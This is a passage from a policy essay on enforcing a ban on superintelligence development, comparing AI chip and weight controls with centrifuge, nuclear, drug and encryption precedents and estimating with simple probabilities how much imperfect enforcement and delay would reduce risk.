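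Centrifuges are the contraband most like AI chips. In both cases, a few companies make the difficult parts, and a buyer who can't get them there would need many years to make their own. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical largely for this reason. But chips are traded in far larger numbers. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, a huge purchase for that trade, while the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies in about six months. Chips also have many ordinary uses, which makes controls on them harder to enforce. A customs officer who finds a crate of centrifuge rotors has good reason to stop it, but a crate of H100s may be going to a hospital or a bank.

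An unusually skilled person could help a banned AI project as A. Q. Khan helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies to approach, and Dutch investigators failed to stop him. Pakistan still needed about a decade, a large budget and thousands of imported parts. An AI researcher who left with a company's methods could move faster, because he could rent most of his equipment.

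Which precedent applies to a data centre depends on its size. Officials can see one with 100,000 chips almost as easily as a poppy field, but one with 1,000 is more like Biopreparat's laboratories, because its purpose is not obvious from the outside.

Weights resemble PGP and the Liberator files, but the largest models are harder to run, which helps the police. PGP ran on any home computer, while a person who copies one of the largest models needs a server with eight advanced chips to run it. Controlling chips could therefore limit what people do with a stolen file, much as controlling uranium limits what they can do with a bomb design, but this would not work for smaller models.

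### When catching most offenders is not enough

Policing drugs is useful even if a dealer escapes, because partial success is worth roughly the harm it prevents. If police could permanently remove half the cocaine on the market, fewer people would become addicted or die, even though the other half got through.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence fear something that a single offender could do to everybody. Suppose that ten secret projects could each build such a system if left alone, and that an agency had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one would succeed is

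1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

The same record would be a great success against cocaine. But to bring the chance that at least one project succeeds below 5 per cent, the agency would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one, and no police force described here has come close to that.

This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that every undetected project succeeds. Breaking a computing limit is far easier than building a superintelligence. Meta used about 38 times the MIRI draft's limit to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the result was an ordinary chatbot by today's standards. If only one undetected project in a hundred built a dangerous system, the same ten projects would carry a risk of about 1 per cent. Nobody knows what share would succeed, and it would rise as algorithms improved.

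Delay can be valuable in itself. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Suppose that without a ban there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody builds it, and that an imperfect ban reduces this to 2 per cent. The average wait would grow from 5 years to 50, and the chance of getting through 20 years without superintelligence would rise from about 1 per cent to 67 per cent.

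Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for this view. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The controls failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea, but few people conclude that the controls were useless. The comparison does not hold after controls fail. Other states can deter a government that has a few bombs, and they have lived with North Korea's since 2006, but nobody could deter a superintelligence if it is as hard to control as Scher and colleagues believe.

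The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. A fifty-year delay would help a great deal if safety research advanced, but the treaty would also restrict some research into how AI systems work. If safety research made no progress, the ban would postpone the danger without reducing it, though people alive in the meantime would still benefit.

Higher costs might work better against developers than they do against cocaine dealers, because some developers say they would rather not race. Scher and colleagues note Elon Musk's suggestion that he joined the race partly because it would happen without him. A ban that seemed likely to hold might persuade such people to stop, whereas cocaine users don't usually want the drug less because others have given it up. But a government that wants a weapon badly enough will bear very high costs, as Pakistan and the Soviet Union did. Raising costs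 would therefore mainly remove private groups and leave state projects.
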